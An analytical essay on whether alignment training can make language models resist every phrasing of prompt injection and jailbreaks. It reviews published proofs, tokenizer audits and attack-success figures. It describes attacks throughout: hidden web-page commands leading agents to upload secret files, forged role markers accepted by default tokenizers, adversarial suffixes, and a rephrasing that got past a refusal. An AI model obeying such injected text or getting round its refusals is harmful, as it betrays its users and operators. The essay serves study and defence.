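# Can alignment training make a language model resist every way an attacker might phrase an attack?

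## What the question asks, and what counts as robust

A language model is a program that extends a text piece by piece. Companies have built such models into assistants that read web pages, email and files for their users, and strangers wrote much of what these assistants read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains, in invisible text, a command to send the user's private files to an outside address. The assistant should summarise the page without sending the files.

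The question here concerns every phrasing of an attack, not just the typical one, because a model that resists one phrasing can fail against another. In early 2023 the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser could summarise the page on screen. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that invisible instructions on the page could steer the chatbot. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked several newer models to summarise a page and let them run commands on a computer that held a file of secrets. The page contained a fake user command to upload the file. A plain version of the command worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model except one small open-weight model, on which it worked in 26%. A more elaborate version worked far more often on the same models.

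Alignment training follows a model's first, general stage of training and shapes what the model does, including whom it obeys and what it refuses. The question is whether this training can make a model follow its operator and its user, and ignore an attacker's instructions, however the attacker words them.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model used as an assistant reads text from several sources. The operator, the person or company that deploys the model, supplies standing instructions. The user makes a request. Tools such as a browser or a search engine return their output, and most recent models also write out some reasoning before they answer or act. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens, short pieces of text encoded as whole numbers.

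Role tags divide the sequence into messages. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, the number 200006 opens a message. The name of a role follows as ordinary text, then the number 200008, the content, and the number 200007, which closes the message. In OpenAI's example, the operator lists a weather function among the available tools, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a line of reasoning that it needs the weather function, writes a call to that function and stops. Software outside the model runs the function and appends the result, 20 degrees and sunny, as a message whose role is the function's name. The software then feeds the sequence back to the model, including the earlier reasoning, and the model continues from the last token. If the tool is a browser instead, that last message contains the stranger's page, including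 the hidden command.

The tags also indicate rank. In the gpt-oss format, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The operator's instructions go in the developer message, while the system message holds basics such as the model's identity and the date. (Many other formats put the operator's instructions in the system message, and most of the research discussed here follows that usage.) The application, not the model, sets each message's role, as OpenAI (2024) specified in the first version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The surrounding software therefore has a record of the channel each text came through, but the model has only the tag, the text's position in the sequence, and the text itself with its wording and style. The two sides disagree about whether training can make the tag outweigh the wording.

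### Injection, jailbreak and rephrasing

In a prompt injection, the model obeys low-authority text as if it had higher authority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, call an injection direct when the application's user types it and indirect when it arrives in third-party material such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, a job applicant attempts an indirect injection by hiding a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview.

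A jailbreak is an attempt by the model's own user to get behaviour that the developer has forbidden, such as help with a phishing email. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The two overlap, since a user may try to get past a prohibition by imitating a system message, and Ye and colleagues count that case as an injection too. But resisting an injection depends on knowing where a command came from, because a command to upload a file may be proper from the user and is improper from a web page. In an ordinary jailbreak, the request does come from the user, and the model should refuse it because of its content. Uncertainty about the source of a text is therefore mainly a problem for resisting injections, while the endless number of possible phrasings makes both kinds of attack hard to resist.

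Rephrasing is any change of wording, language, format or encoding that leaves the meaning of a request the same. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, include paraphrase, translation, altered formatting, disguised characters and appended strings of meaningless tokens. They treat all phrasings of a request as one equivalence class, writing u ≡ u′ when u and u′ express the same content for the task at hand. Their theorem does not depend on exactly which phrasings an application counts as equivalent. In practice people count different phrasings as equivalent, and a dispute in June 2026, described below, was partly about this.

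### How the dispute began

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text into French. The text contained a contrary instruction, which GPT-3 followed even when the prompt warned that the text might contain directions designed to trick it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database runs part of that input as code. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the input to the database separately. Willison wanted a language model that took instructions and text as separate inputs in the same way, but by April 2023 he had come to think this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the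 current architecture.

Within days, strangers had used the attack to get threats out of a recruitment company's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) then set out the standard a defence would have to meet. Willison argued that no amount of automated testing could make a developer certain that nobody would find an unforeseen phrasing. A defence that worked in 99% of cases would only postpone the exploit, and its reliability would be in doubt again with each new version of the model. Willison still hoped that model providers could cleanly separate instructions from user input, but asked for formal research proving that the separation gave "rock-solid protection".

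The next exchange concerned delimiters, marks that a developer puts around untrusted text to set it apart. A 2023 course on prompting, made in partnership with OpenAI, recommended them to help prevent prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, got past them with text that contained no delimiters but presented the requested summary as already finished and then set a new task. Two of the post's observations have since become the main arguments against relying on training. The first is that any difference between instructions and user input gets "flattened down" to a single sequence of integers, and the second is that the working example was only one of an "effectively infinite set of possible attacks".

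In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a fuller answer, an instruction hierarchy in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything found in tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply it and reported gains in robustness of up to 63%, and of up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks. As they acknowledge, Chen and colleagues had already trained models to ignore every instruction in the user's input. A model following the hierarchy has to be more selective, because lower-ranked instructions are often harmless and useful. For example, a chatbot that an operator has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if the user asks it to.

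The paper ended with an admission that its models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". Willison (2024), in a short post also titled *The Instruction Hierarchy*, quoted the admission and called the paper by far the most detailed that OpenAI had published on the subject. Willison argued that "improved" is not good enough, because an attacker who faces worse odds will try harder until something works. OpenAI nevertheless named the hierarchy as a basis of its safety training in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), and in March 2026 it described a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction a level of authority.

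### Three readings of "robust"

Wallace and colleagues could be right that training had made the model much more robust, and Willison could be right that it was not robust enough to rely on, because the word covers several claims. Let x be a phrasing of some attack, and say that x succeeds if the attacker gets what was wanted. The claim that a model is robust may then mean any of the following:

- (a) Perfect resistance: no phrasing x ever succeeds.
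- (b) A low rate on a stated distribution: if someone draws x at random from a named distribution D, then Pr[x succeeds] ≤ ε for some small number ε.
- (c) Resistance within a budget: no attacker with at most k attempts and a stated amount of computing power succeeds. A version that allows for luck says that any such attacker succeeds with probability at most δ.

Perfect resistance implies the other two. A low rate on a distribution does not imply resistance within a budget, because the attacker chooses x and has no reason to choose it the way the testers did. Suppose a hundred out of a million phrasings of one command work. Testers who draw phrasings uniformly at random will measure a success rate of about 0.01%, but an attacker with a good method of finding one of the hundred may need only one attempt. A model can still be resistant within a budget when those hundred phrasings exist, as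 long as finding one takes more than the attacker's budget allows. Resistance within a budget also implies a low rate on D whenever the budget allows sampling from D, since the attacker could draw a single phrasing and try it.

The readings also differ in what would count as evidence. One working phrasing refutes perfect resistance, but no finite amount of testing can establish it over an unlimited set of phrasings. That requires a guarantee, meaning a proof that no input of a stated kind causes failure. A low rate on D is an ordinary statistical estimate. Its accuracy depends on the sample, and its relevance to real attacks depends on how relevant D is to them. Resistance within a budget is the hardest to assess by experiment, because even if a strong attacker fails, another with the same budget and a better idea might succeed.

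The question is only interesting for a model that remains useful, since a model that refused every request would satisfy all three definitions and be useless. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be safe from injection but much worse at following instructions in general.

The two sides disagree less about perfect resistance than their rhetoric suggests. Pant and colleagues deny that any defence working wholly inside the model's shared representations can guarantee it, but they add that some defences may still work better than others in practice. Late in the paper they introduce an attacker with a computing budget. They say a larger budget should make malicious text harder to tell from trusted text, but they describe this as an empirical expectation and have not proved it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be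 worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" and advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. The same month, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and said it aimed to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". OpenAI was therefore aiming for resistance within a budget, though it didn't specify a number of attempts or an amount of computing power.

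Most published measurements are rates on a distribution of attacks. They include the gains that Wallace and colleagues reported, even those on unfamiliar types of attack, and Anthropic's May 2025 score for Claude Opus 4, which stopped 89% of attacks in a prompt injection test with its safeguards on. Willison replied that in application security even 99% is "a failing grade". His objection concerns the attacker's budget, since attackers can keep trying. Ye and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two measures by noting that models with near-perfect benchmark scores have fallen to human testers at rates approaching 100%.

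So researchers still disagree about whether training can make a model resist attackers with a limited budget, how large that budget can be, and how far a falling attack success rate on test sets is evidence of that resistance.

The choice of reading had consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off all its customers to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it called narrow and non-universal. A single narrow jailbreak is a failure by the standard of perfect resistance. Whether it is a failure by the other two standards depends on how often such wordings work and how hard they are to find. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the government's report, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but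 complied when the testers asked it to fix the code, and the testers then turned the output into test scripts by hand. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass, since repairing code is legitimate defensive work. Her view treats the second request as a different one, but anyone who thinks it was the same request in other words will count it as a successful rephrasing.

Skeptics make two main arguments against relying on training to secure a model. First, the model cannot be certain who wrote a text, because any evidence of the source arrives in the same sequence as everything else it reads. Second, there will always be more ways to phrase an attack than training covers. Proponents answer that a model can learn to resist rephrased attacks as it learns other general skills, by generalizing from examples, and that measured failure rates are falling.

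## The argument that the model cannot be sure who is speaking

A language model computes the probability of each possible response from its input alone. Let h be everything that happened before the response, including who wrote which text, and let x(h) be the token sequence that the surrounding software builds from h as the model's input. Suppose that in one history the user asks the assistant to upload a file, and in another an attacker plants the same request. If both histories produce the same token sequence, the model uploads the file with the same probability p in both. It therefore obeys the attacker with probability p and fails the user with probability 1 − p, so the two failure rates sum to 1 whatever p is. Training cannot change that sum, because it only changes the function the model computes from x.

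This version of the argument is valid, but it applies only when the whole sequences match, and an attacker who controls one web page controls only part of the sequence. Published versions are therefore meant to support a similar conclusion from the weaker premise that trusted and untrusted text look alike to the model even when the full sequences differ.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) give a short version of this argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They consider a system that decides what counts as a command using only the content of its tokens. An attacker can write anything into that content, including imitation system prompts and strings optimised to cross whatever boundary the system has learned. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that some attacker text will pass for a command "with non-zero probability". This is almost automatic for a language model,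 because its final step usually gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every harmful output therefore has some chance of appearing on any input. The theorem rules out a failure rate of zero, but the rate could still be as low as one in a billion. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit. They deny that training can give a deterministic guarantee, but they do not claim that every deployment will be compromised.

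### The shared embedding and the control path

Pant and colleagues try to locate the problem inside the model. A model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, which it looks up in a table called the embedding. The table has one row per token, so the word "send" gets the same vector in the operator's instructions as in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues measured how many tokens four public collections of system prompts share with 50,000 user messages. Of the tokens in the system prompts, 82.3% also occurred in the user messages under Mistral 7B's vocabulary, 65.7% under Llama 3.1's and 61.5% under Qwen 2.5's.

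Their provenance-recovery theorem concerns an ideal observer who sees one vector Z from inside the model and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. Z may be the embedding of a single token or a hidden state, one of the vectors that the model computes in its later layers. If the two sources are equally likely, the observer's least possible error rate is

P* = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The formula follows from the observer's best strategy, which is to name the source more likely to produce the observed value of Z.

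For example, suppose that 98% of trusted text produces vectors that untrusted text never produces, and vice versa, and that the vectors from the remaining 2% of each have the same distribution. Then TV is 0.98. The observer is right about the distinctive 98% and has a 50% chance of being right about the rest, so its error rate is 1%.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, but an attacker may never succeed even when the error rate is positive. The observer in the example could call every ambiguous vector untrusted. The overall error rate would still be 1%, but every error would be a trusted text treated as untrusted. An assistant that worked this way would never obey the attacker, but it would ignore 2% of its legitimate instructions. That share becomes too large to accept only if attackers can imitate most of what the operator and the user would send.

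The second theorem, on the control path, concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer (the design behind most current language models) moves information between positions in the sequence. Take a position c whose hidden state helps determine whether the model calls a tool. Attention updates that state with a weighted sum over the positions the model has read, which Pant and colleagues split by source:

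update at c = Σ (trusted j) α_cj W h_j + Σ (untrusted j) α_cj W h_j.

Here h_j is the vector at position j, W is a matrix fixed by training, and α_cj is the weight that position c places on position j. If the weights on untrusted positions sum to more than zero, untrusted text enters the computation behind the decision. That sum must be above zero in any useful assistant, because a model that put no weight on a web page could not summarise it.

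That is true, but text can enter a model's computation without controlling the result. Later layers can cancel its contribution, and an assistant has to read a hidden command even to warn the user about it. Pant and colleagues try to close this gap with a proposition that, under two assumptions about the model's weights, almost any change in the relevant hidden state changes the output probabilities. But a change in probability from one in a billion to two in a billion would satisfy the proposition. In their own experiment, they gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a financial company's system prompt with strict rules for refusal, and tried five injection techniques. Both models refused every time, though the injected text changed the length and wording of their replies. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this shows exposure and not a reversed refusal. To prove that training cannot make a model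 resist every phrasing of an attack, they need a further lemma about phrasings that training never covers.

### From single words to whole sequences

The overlap is indisputable for single tokens, but an assistant reads the whole sequence, with its positions and role tags, so it doesn't have to work out who wrote "send" from the vector for that token alone. Suppose every user message opens with a tag that an attacker cannot write. Then a sequence in which the user gives a command can never be identical to one in which a web page contains that command. The two sets of sequences don't overlap, so the TV between them is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero.

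Hidden states combine information from many positions, so they could also carry the text's source. Pant and colleagues assume, without proof, that the hidden states of trusted and untrusted text overlap. They argue that a model with fully separated states could not process user input in the same space as instructions. But it could if each hidden state had one extra coordinate, set to +1 for trusted text and −1 for untrusted text, with the other coordinates unchanged. The two groups would then be separate, and the model could still process their content in the same way.

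*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving a word the same embedding wherever it occurs does not by itself prevent a transformer from identifying who sent a message. The proof constructs a transformer that uses such embeddings and has only two layers, each with one attention head. The first layer records, at each position, whether the preceding token was a genuine start-of-message marker. The second finds the latest user or tool label that directly follows such a marker. If genuine markers never occur inside a message's content, this network identifies who sent the preceding message in every conversation up to a fixed length, whatever an attacker puts in the content. Edelman and colleagues chose the weights by hand and do not prove that training would find them.

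Pant and colleagues did look for overlap in a real model. They ran 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged the hidden states over each text, and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups. MMD is the distance between the groups' averages after a kernel function maps each sample into a feature space.

| Layer | MMD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.606 |
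| 8 | 0.908 |
| 16 | 0.885 |
| 24 | 0.805 |
| 31 | 0.755 |

They infer that the model partly separates the two kinds of text in its early-middle layers, loses some of that separation later, and never separates them fully. The last inference fails because a moderate MMD, unlike a moderate TV, does not imply any overlap. In the extra-coordinate example above, if the other coordinates vary widely and have the same distribution in both groups, the MMD is close to zero even though the groups do not overlap at all. Averaging over a whole text also hides what happens at the positions where the model decides whether to refuse or call a tool.

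### Whether an attacker can write the tag

Pant and colleagues anticipate the objection that tags could tell the model who is speaking. They reply that a token's position shows only where it is in the text, not who wrote it, and that an attacker can include ordinary markers because they belong to the same vocabulary as all other text. The only exception to their theorem would be a tag that users cannot write and that persists through every layer of the model.

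Whether an attacker can write a marker depends on the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens. It can convert the characters of a marker either to the single reserved number used at real message boundaries during training or to several ordinary tokens that spell the marker out. Mistral, a French developer of language models, lists robustness to prompt injection among its reasons for using reserved control tokens. But the protection fails if the tokenizer also produces the reserved number when an attacker types the marker. Willison (2024) reported that the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3 did this by default, converting the typed assistant marker to the reserved number 32001, while an optional setting produced six ordinary tokens instead. Willison thought the standard function for assembling a conversation should handle this correctly, but wanted confirmation.

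An audit two years later, *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026), found the opposite. It started from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and analysed the 256 tokenizers that loaded and had a usable chat format. All 256 accepted forged markers by default, and 99.6% also accepted them through the standard function. With the optional setting switched on, 56.6% still accepted at least one. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has declared special, and many developers have not declared the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The gap remained in 84.7% of Qwen tokenizers, but in none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the setting missed tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models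 use. So for many people who run open-weight models themselves, Pant and colleagues are right that an attacker can forge the tags.

They are wrong to treat this as a property of the architecture, because Yang and colleagues fixed it without changing the model. In their scheme, the software writes the reserved numbers directly, and message content goes through a separate encoder that cannot turn any string into a reserved number. This guarantees that no message can produce a marker. In a check with 16,415 altered markers, 27.3% put a reserved number into the sequence by default, 5.1% did so with the optional setting on, and none did under the new scheme. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% before.

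Researchers who train models against injection generally assume that such a barrier exists. *SecPO* (2026), for example, assumes that malicious text may contain imitation delimiters but cannot escape the role of the message it arrives in. This assumption is reasonable if a deployment tokenizes properly, but false if it uses the defaults Yang and colleagues tested.

### Data that must influence the output

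Some writers think the main difficulty would remain even if every text were perfectly tagged with its source. pnote.eu's *Prompt injection is not about segmentation* describes a model that was told to check the grammar of a message. Halfway through, the message contained a request for a joke about pirates instead, and the model told one. In a separate request, the same model correctly divided the input into the instruction and the data. The post concludes that the model could tell the two apart, and that the hard part is controlling how the data influences the model. The data must have some influence, since the model can't check a message's grammar without referring to the message, and training only approximately separates wanted influence from unwanted. This is a single anecdote, and labelling a text when asked is easier than resisting it in the middle of another task. But it does show that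 a model may be able to identify the source of a text without acting on that knowledge.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier draws a stronger conclusion in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). The old telephone network carried commands and conversations on the same line until engineers separated them. Schneier argues that nobody can separate commands from data in a language model, because letting data change its behaviour is "a feature, not a bug".

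The comparison with SQL injection fails here because a database never needs a customer's name to change which query it runs, but a user may want the text an assistant reads to change what it does. For example, the user might ask it to go through the inbox and do what the manager has requested. The manager's email and a stranger's email both arrive correctly tagged as tool output, and the assistant should act only on the manager's. The tag prevents the assistant from mistaking either email for the user's own message, but it doesn't identify which email the user meant. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests cases like this, in which the assistant has to use context to judge the authority claimed in an email.

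Schneier's conclusion is too strong if it means that a model cannot treat commands and data differently at all. A model can summarise a page without letting the page control its tools. But the summary has to depend on the page, so the absolute separation that databases have is the wrong goal for the model itself. The right goal is to allow some effects of a text and prevent others, which is harder to specify.

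### Identical inputs and unused labels

The strict argument applies in full when the inputs are identical. With a default tokenizer, an attacker who controls a tool result can forge the end of that result and the start of a user message, and arrange the rest so that the genuine closing marker still fits. The model can then receive exactly the same tokens as in a conversation where the user did give the command. Better tokenization prevents this forgery, but other cases remain because a tag records the channel the text came through, not who wrote it. If a user pastes a stranger's paragraph into a request, or someone else types at the user's computer, the text arrives with a genuine user tag. A false claim in an email can also match a true one word for word.

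In all other cases the inputs differ, so a model could treat them differently, but current models often don't. Edelman and colleagues put imitation markers, written in ordinary tokens, inside tool results. Models refuse some malicious tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also measured how often each model carried out the same kind of task for the real user. The tasks came from the office part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool use.

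| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

In a second test, with everyday tasks such as forwarding an email, attacks using a forged user succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These tests did not escape special characters in the attacker's text, as some tools do. The attack failed on Claude Opus 5 under AgentDojo's default format, but with another common format and its usual escaping, it succeeded 83.6% as often as a real request.

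Several frontier models obeyed a forged user almost as readily as a real one, even though a two-layer network could have told them apart. The construction by Edelman and colleagues suggests why. One of its weights determines whether imitation markers count as real. The network computes the same thing on any conversation without imitations, whether or not that weight is set correctly. Training on data without forgeries therefore does not push a model toward the correct rule.

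Ordinary training does teach models to give the label some weight. Zhan and colleagues sent models the same forged marker text either as a reserved number or as ordinary tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks meant to make the model call a harmful tool succeeded 98.2% of the time with reserved numbers and 39.7% without them. Two other model families showed similar drops, while on Qwen3-8B the drop was 8 points or less. In three pairs of models, the version with instruction tuning (training on examples of followed instructions) had the stronger preference for the reserved marker. But an attacker who searched for substitute spellings, using ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to the reserved ones, raised the success rate on Llama back to 92.2%, because the model also responded to tokens that resembled the label.

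Yang and colleagues found that the value of an unforgeable marker also depends on the operator's instructions. When the system message only stated the task, removing the reserved numbers reduced the success rate of a forged user turn from 99.9% to 92.8%, averaged over five models. When the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data, the same change reduced the rate from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3 8B.

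A more thorough approach is to put the label into every token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, turning every pair of coordinates (a, b) into (−b, a). A word then has one vector as an instruction and another as data, and nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation. Pant and colleagues cite this design as one that escapes their theorem. It escapes the part about recovering the source, but the control-path theorem still applies because attention carries data into the model's decisions. Without any training on attacks, the rotation reduced the average success rate of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, compared with models that had only delimiters and a prompt. The remaining attacks succeeded even though every token of the injected command was correctly labeled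 as data.

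## The argument that training always leaves phrasings unseen

Even if a model can identify the source of every text, it still has to use that information correctly however an attacker words a command, and its training can include only some of the wordings. A request with 40 places where either of two words would work has 2⁴⁰ wordings, about a trillion, and translating it, encoding it or adding meaningless tokens creates more.

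### Equal decisions for equal meanings

Pant and colleagues build the second half of their proof on this mismatch. The property they want is called Semantic-Faithful Control: two untrusted texts with the same meaning must lead the model to the same decisions. Let s be the operator's instructions, u an untrusted text, and s‖u the two joined into one sequence. From this sequence the model computes a probability for each action open to it. Write C(s‖u) for the probabilities of the decisions that carry authority: whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, where to route the request and whether to write to memory. The property holds if, for every s, u and u′,

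u ≡ u′ implies C(s‖u) = C(s‖u′).

A model with this property can still base its decision on a text's meaning, so it can refuse a harmful request and grant a harmless one. But it cannot refuse a request in plain English and grant the same request in base64, an encoding that writes any data with 64 ordinary characters. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement, because anything weaker would let an attacker change an authorisation by changing the encoding.

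If the property held, a tester could conclude from one refusal that the model refuses every phrasing of that request equally often, without trying the other trillion phrasings.

A model that obeys the attacker in every phrasing satisfies this definition, since its decisions never depend on the wording, but it isn't secure. The definition is also stricter than security needs, because it requires exactly equal probabilities. If a model refuses one phrasing of a harmful request with probability 0.99999 and another with probability 0.99998, it violates the definition, even though an attacker gains almost nothing from the difference. A version that allowed the probabilities to differ by a small amount would be closer to what an operator cares about.

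### What finite training cannot certify

The next step in the proof is what Pant and colleagues call the finite-coverage lemma. They hold the operator's instructions fixed and consider all the phrasings of some request, assuming that there are infinitely many, or at least far more than any training set could hold. According to the lemma, correct behaviour on the finite set of phrasings used in training cannot, by itself, guarantee correct behaviour on every phrasing.

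Since T is finite, some phrasing u* lies outside it. It is a different token sequence from everything in T, so in general the model receives different vectors. Training constrained the model's output on the members of T, but the architecture doesn't force the model to respond to u* as it does to any of them. The model can therefore behave correctly on T and still fail on u*.

This is true of anything learned from examples. A program that has learned to add from a million correct sums isn't guaranteed to get the next one right either. The lemma doesn't include probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a failure on u* is likely or extremely rare. That depends on how training generalises, which only measurement can determine.

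The words "by itself" also matter, because a guarantee could come from analysing the trained weights instead of counting examples. Edelman and colleagues' proof for their two-layer network is a small example, since it covers conversations that nobody ran through the network. The lemma doesn't rule out a similar proof for a model with billions of trained weights, though one would be far harder to produce.

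### The main theorem and its last step

The main theorem combines the lemma with the results on the shared embedding and the control path. It has three premises. Untrusted text enters the computation behind the model's decisions. The model can infer the source of a text only from shared representations, with some unavoidable error. And the phrasings of a request are infinite or very numerous, while only finite training makes the model treat them alike. The stated conclusion is that no mechanism working wholly inside the shared representations can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control on all inputs. The proof goes as follows:

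1. Untrusted text reaches the decision, and the model cannot identify the source perfectly. Any defence inside the model must therefore rely on distinctions that it has learned.
2. By the lemma, there is a phrasing u* on which correct behaviour in training does not settle what the model will do.
3. The defence therefore cannot guarantee that C(s‖u*) equals C(s‖u), where u is a phrasing from training with the same meaning. "Hence" the equality fails for this pair, and perfect Semantic-Faithful Control is impossible.

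The last inference is invalid because it goes from "nobody can guarantee that these are equal" to "these are unequal". A locksmith who has tried a thousand keys in a lock cannot guarantee that no other key opens it, but this does not mean that another key does.

A model can have this property, at least in part. A model that never uses a tool, whatever it reads, has the property for tool use, because the probability of a call is zero under every phrasing. Pant and colleagues make two assumptions about the model's weights that would exclude such a model, but they use these assumptions only for a separate proposition and state that the main theorem does not need them.

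Adding the assumptions to the theorem would help to close the gap, but it would also make the result nearly empty. If almost every change of wording moves the probabilities a little, then exact equality fails even in a model that no attacker ever gets past. So the theorem is either unproved or about differences that may be far too small to matter.

In Pant and colleagues' behavioural test, both models refused all five attacks, which illustrates how far a violation can be from a successful attack. The researchers accept that the changes they saw in the replies are not violations under their strict definition, which covers only decisions such as refusal. The test also could not have detected a small violation, because the models always chose the most probable next token. A refusal whose probability fell from 99% to 80% could have produced the same text.

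The suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 are better evidence. They are meaningless strings, and appending them to harmful requests made several aligned models comply instead of refusing. This shows that those models were not perfectly resistant, but it doesn't show the same for other models. Researchers also found the strings through an automated search. The theorem did not predict which strings would work, or that any would work on a model trained later.

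In their abstract and discussion, Pant and colleagues make the narrower claim that mechanisms inside the shared representations cannot guarantee perfect prevention. The lemma supports this claim only if the guarantee has to come from training examples alone. It does not support their corollary that perfect prevention is impossible.

The narrower claim is only about perfect resistance and, strictly, only about whether anyone could know that a trained model has it. It is close to Willison's 2022 objection to relying on tests. It implies nothing about a low failure rate on a stated distribution, or about resistance within a budget, because the lemma doesn't cover how common the bad phrasings are or how hard they are to find. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program outside the model authorises tool calls, so an operator who wants a guarantee for some action can have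 such a program make the decision instead of the model.

### Drawing out a rare behaviour with a long prompt

The finite-coverage lemma leaves open whether a successful phrasing exists. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that such a phrasing exists, given certain assumptions about how a model's behaviour is put together.

They treat a model as a probability distribution P over whole texts, and write it as a mixture of two components:

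P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ produces text like a badly behaved author's, and P₊ produces text like a well-behaved author's. The weight α is the share of P₋ before the model has read any prompt. The idea is that the model has learned to imitate the many kinds of author who wrote its training data. Alignment training then makes α small.

The main theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
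- P₋ stays bad whatever it reads. A scoring function gives every sentence a value from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of P₋'s next sentence is at most some negative number γ after any prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. However long the text already is, the next sentence that P₋ writes is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale.

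Under these assumptions, a prompt is evidence about which author is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt are its prior odds, α/(1 − α), times P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt). Each sentence written in the manner of P₋ multiplies the odds by a typical factor of at least e^β.

Wolf and colleagues estimated the parameters for models from the Llama family on behaviours such as disagreeableness. Their estimates were 18 to 30 for the natural logarithm of 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. If ln(1/α) is 18 and β is 5, the bad component starts with odds of e⁻¹⁸, or about one to 66 million, and each sentence multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148.

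| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 66 million | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | 1 to 440,000 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 1 to 3,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,100 to 1 | 99.9% |

The formal result gives a prompt length, in sentences, of

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4),

at which some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of γ or below. With ε = 0.01 and the same values for α and β, this comes to 4.8, so five sentences are enough.

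The result is worrying because the required length grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. If further training makes that component a million times rarer, the required length increases by ln(1,000,000)/5, which is less than three sentences. Sampling a thousand replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds fewer than two. A standing instruction to behave well hinders the attacker more, because the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies, which count as evidence for P₊.

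Alignment training might help the attacker in one respect. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in the aligned model than in one without alignment training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so each sentence of a bad prompt shifts the odds further toward it.

### Whether a model has such a component

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires considerably more than a nonzero probability of bad behaviour, although they summarise it as covering any behaviour that has one. For example, if a model misbehaves with probability one in a billion at every sentence, regardless of what came before, that probability is nonzero but no prompt can raise it.

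The theorem does not apply to this model because no bad component with a fixed weight exists. If there were a component that always misbehaved, with weight α, then a run of n bad sentences would have a probability of at least α for every n. In this model the probability of such a run is 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive α. (A component that misbehaves most of the time fails for a similar reason.)

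The argument depends on whether alignment training leaves a simulated author who keeps behaving badly once a prompt has elicited them, or whether it makes bad behaviour less likely even after a bad beginning. Both are possible in principle.

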